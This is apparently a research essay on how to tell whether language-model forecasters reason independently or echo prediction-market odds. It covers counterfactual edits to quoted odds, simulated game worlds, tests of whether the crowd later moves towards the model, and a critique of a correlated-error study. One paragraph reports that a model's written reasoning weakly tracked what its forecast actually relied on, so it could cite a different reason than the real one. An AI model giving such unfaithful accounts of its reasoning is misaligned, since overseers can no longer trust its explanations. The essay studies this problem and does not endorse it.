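Lee and colleagues came close to this design when they had models forecast when 1% of each market's life had passed. GPT-5.2's Brier score was 8.5% better than the market's with search and 12.5% better without it. Without search, the model couldn't have looked up the current odds, but it could have remembered relevant events, because one market lasted 337 days and must have opened months before some models' training data ended. A live version would avoid this problem, though the model could still repeat expectations published before the market opened.

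Researchers can test whether a model is echoing the crowd by removing reported odds and expert expectations from the news it is given. In 6,990 articles that mentioned prediction markets, Ibrahim and Zaki found 1,582 sentences that quoted market odds. Blocking market websites would not remove these sentences. Polymarket has an agreement with the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, and rival markets have similar agreements with CNN, CNBC and Fox. The journalists quoted prominent markets most often, so the risk of an echo is probably greatest on well-known questions.

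A method from the same study could help automate the removal. Ibrahim and Zaki used text patterns and a language model to find sentences that quoted odds, and a human checker agreed with 98.7% of the labels the model gave to such sentences. That figure measures only false alarms. A researcher who wants to remove every human forecast also needs to know how many the method misses, and has to search for polls of economists, bookmakers' odds and phrases such as "widely expected".

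The model should forecast each question three times: with the full articles, with any human expectations stated in them removed, and with an equal amount of other text removed. The third forecast is a control, because deleting any text could make a forecast worse by giving the model less to read. If the model's contribution beyond the crowd's forecast disappears only when the expectations are removed, it was probably an echo. If the contribution remains without them, echoes from the supplied articles can't explain it, although the model may still remember human forecasts from its training data.

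Researchers can also change a reported forecast and leave everything else alone. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) uses this design for company earnings. Language models received real accounts from 50 company-quarters, without names or dates, and a fictional research note. The note's estimate varied while the public information stayed fixed. For an election question, the researcher could change a bookmaker's probability in an article from 60% to 40%. If the model's forecast falls by 10 percentage points, it has moved by half as much as the bookmaker's probability. That fraction measures how much the forecast depends on the odds. Such dependence isn't necessarily a fault, because good odds are evidence.

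Changing a model's inputs is a better way to find out what its forecast relies on than reading its explanation. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a small forecasting model by removing one news article at a time. Across 1,303 removals, the change in the forecast was only weakly related to the change in the written reasoning (correlation 0.215). A model could therefore rely on an article that quotes market odds and give a different reason for its forecast.

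### Questions no crowd has considered

Questions with no crowd forecast are a stronger test of independence, because nobody has published a probability to copy. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about real events and resolve them several months later. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. The better models still did better without a market price for the exact question. About 5% of the resolutions were wrong, which matters more for comparing models with similar scores than for this ranking.

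People form expectations about real events even when no prediction market covers them. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench generates some of its questions from Yahoo Finance data. A share price already reflects what investors think. Similarly, an automatically written question about a company's sales may have no prediction market, but dozens of analysts may have estimated those sales.

Simulated worlds avoid this problem. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations compete. The model reads a report on a game in progress and forecasts what happens when the simulation continues. One question, quoted in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), is whether the Romans will have more money on turn 180 than they had on turn 60. Newspapers don't cover this, so the model has no published opinion to repeat. Alexander explains that researchers can also replay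 the game many times and compare a forecast with how often the event happens instead of with a single outcome.

A model that forecasts these games well can estimate probabilities without human forecasts of the event. It may still copy a market price when one is available, since copying is easier and often more accurate. A model that forecasts the games badly isn't necessarily echoing the crowd, because it may have misunderstood the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that models did much worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if one party won an election. According to Alexander, the models seemed to misunderstand what such questions meant.

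### Does the crowd later move towards the model?

If a model has evidence that the crowd will only take into account later, the gap between their forecasts should predict how the crowd moves. The regression is

crowd's change over the next week = a + β × (model's forecast − crowd's forecast today)

Suppose that on 100 questions the crowd's forecasts average 70% and the model's average 55%. A week later, the crowd's average has fallen to 67%. On another 100 questions, the crowd averages 50% and the model 65%, and after a week the crowd's average has risen to 53%. In both groups, the crowd has moved 3 points towards the model, a fifth of the 15-point gap, so β is 0.2 and a is zero. If the model's forecasts have moved only 1 point towards the crowd's original position over the same week, most of the convergence came from the crowd.

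A copy of the current price can't pass this test, because there is no gap between it and the crowd's forecast. The test also gives an answer before the questions resolve, and it requires less data. Suppose the best combination of the two forecasts lies a fifth of the way from the crowd's to the model's, and the crowd moves half that distance within a week. If gaps are typically 10 points and the crowd's other weekly moves are typically 8 points, about 400 independent questions would probably be enough to detect the movement. Detecting the same information from outcomes, which typically differ from the crowd's forecast by 40 points, would take about 2,500.

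Crosier used a similar method to test whether the weather forecast follows the temperature market or the market follows the forecast. When the two differed by a typical 1.49°F, the next update of the best public forecast moved 0.063°F towards the market. When that forecast changed by a typical 0.43°F, the market moved 0.016°F in the same direction. Crosier concludes that the public forecast moves towards the market about four times as far as the market moves towards it. But the forecast moved 0.042°F per degree of disagreement and the market moved 0.037°F per degree of forecast change, which are almost equal, so most of the fourfold difference arises because the typical disagreement is larger than the typical forecast change. A test of a model and a crowd should use the gap between them to predict how each one moves.

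Noise in today's price can also produce a positive β. If the price is temporarily too high, the model's forecast will tend to be below it, and the price will tend to fall as the noise fades. With noise of about 2 points and gaps of about 10, this alone gives a β of about 0.04 (2²/10²), as large as Crosier's coefficient. The simplest fix is to calculate the gap with today's price but measure the movement from tomorrow's.

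A positive β can also mean that the model received news before the crowd did, or that traders saw its forecast and copied it. Keeping the forecasts secret until the test ends rules out copying, unless traders can get the same forecasts from a public model. The crowd could also be moving towards a popular mistake, so the researcher should still check the forecasts against the outcomes.

The models' forecasts must also predate the crowd's movement. Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts tended to move towards the models' (correlation 0.20). But Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025, so their training data very likely covered the months in which the crowd moved. After accounting for the outcomes, he found no clear sign that ChatGPT had influenced people, though his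 test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

### What correlated errors can and can't reveal

The main part of Spiro's study tests whether different models make the same mistakes. Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and calculated each model's error as its forecast minus the outcome. The errors had an average correlation of about 0.77, ranging from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs of models. Spiro concludes that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

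That conclusion is too strong, because errors on yes-or-no questions are highly correlated even between forecasters who share no information. If one person always answers 50% and another always answers 60%, their errors have a correlation of exactly 1.

The same thing happens with informed forecasters. Suppose two forecasters start from 50% and have independent evidence, so that each answers either 70% or 30% and leans the right way 70% of the time. Each forecaster's error is 0.3 when leaning the right way and 0.7 otherwise. Whatever the outcome, both err in the same direction, by 0.42 on average, so the covariance of their errors is 0.42², or 0.176. The variance is 0.21, so the correlation is 0.84. Their errors are more highly correlated than those of Spiro's models, even though the two forecasters share no evidence.

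The published scores also imply that GPT-4o and Claude typically differed by about 25 percentage points on the same question, even though they were the most highly correlated pair. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the comparison is informative only if the human figures also come from signed errors on yes-or-no questions. Lee and colleagues report much lower correlations, 0.19 to 0.41, between models and the market. They correlated the sizes of the errors and ignored their direction, a method that would give a correlation of zero for the two independent forecasters above.

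Shared sources are still a plausible part of the explanation. All three of Spiro's models overestimated how often events happen, by 7 to 14 points on average, which shared surprise alone probably wouldn't cause. The companies train their models on much of the same internet text and then adjust them with similar methods. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes correlated errors among trading agents to one such method, training models to give answers people prefer. Models could acquire the same bias this way without copying forecasts from each other or a crowd.

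Copying the Metaculus crowd does not explain Spiro's result well. The crowd's Brier score was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161. Models that had repeated the crowd's forecasts would have scored much closer to 0.084.

Leaked outcomes affect the correlation in ways that are hard to predict. A leak to every model brings all their errors close to zero, while a leak to only one makes the errors differ and lowers the correlation. Spiro marked a question as probably leaked when all three models gave the actual outcome more than 95%, and 154 of the 568 questions met that test. Without them the average correlation was 0.78, almost unchanged. The filter can't catch leaks to only one or two models, and it removes questions that were simply easy. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be a useful further check, since this removes most of the effect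 of shared surprise.

Spiro also compared the models' bias by topic with the human crowd's bias before ChatGPT. The correlation was 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training data. But the comparison covers only five topics, and the result is not quite significant (p = 0.053). Both had by far their largest bias on technology, at about 25 points, and the correlation across the other four topics is only 0.55.

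The human figure for technology comes from 16 questions. If two more of those events had happened, the crowd's bias would have been about 12 points instead of 25, and the models' bias would have been lower too. An unusual run of outcomes can therefore make human and model biases look alike. In later questions the correlation was −0.28, but some topics had as few as six questions, and chance could easily explain the change between the periods. This study is weak evidence for inherited bias, though the hypothesis is reasonable.

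### Which explanations each result leaves

| Pattern of results | Explanations still possible |
|---|---|
| The model adds nothing to the crowd's forecast, and when both say 70%, about 70% of events happen | Copying, the same evidence used separately, or a crowd that already knows what the model knows |
| The model adds nothing, and its forecast follows a change made to the reported odds | Reliance on reported odds, perhaps alongside some reasoning of its own |
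| The model adds nothing, but it forecasts simulated worlds well | An ability to reason, with either shared evidence or copying on real questions |
| The gain disappears against a slightly later crowd forecast | Newer news, or a crowd that quickly adopts the model's forecast |
| The gain disappears after a correction for the crowd's bias on each topic | A known crowd bias |
| The gain disappears once recent prices are in the regression | Noise in the current price |
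| The gain disappears once bookmakers' or specialists' forecasts are in the regression | An echo of those forecasts, or separate use of the same evidence |
| When both say 70% from a 50% starting point, about 84% of events happen, and both are calibrated | Separate evidence, which may be the model's own or another group's forecast |
| The gap predicts the crowd's later movement, with noise and newer news excluded | Evidence the crowd had missed, an echo of a better-informed group, or traders following the model |
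| The gain survives all these checks, including the removal of reported expectations | Independent reasoning, or human forecasts remembered from training |
| Several models' errors are highly correlated | Shared surprise, shared sources or training methods, or copying |
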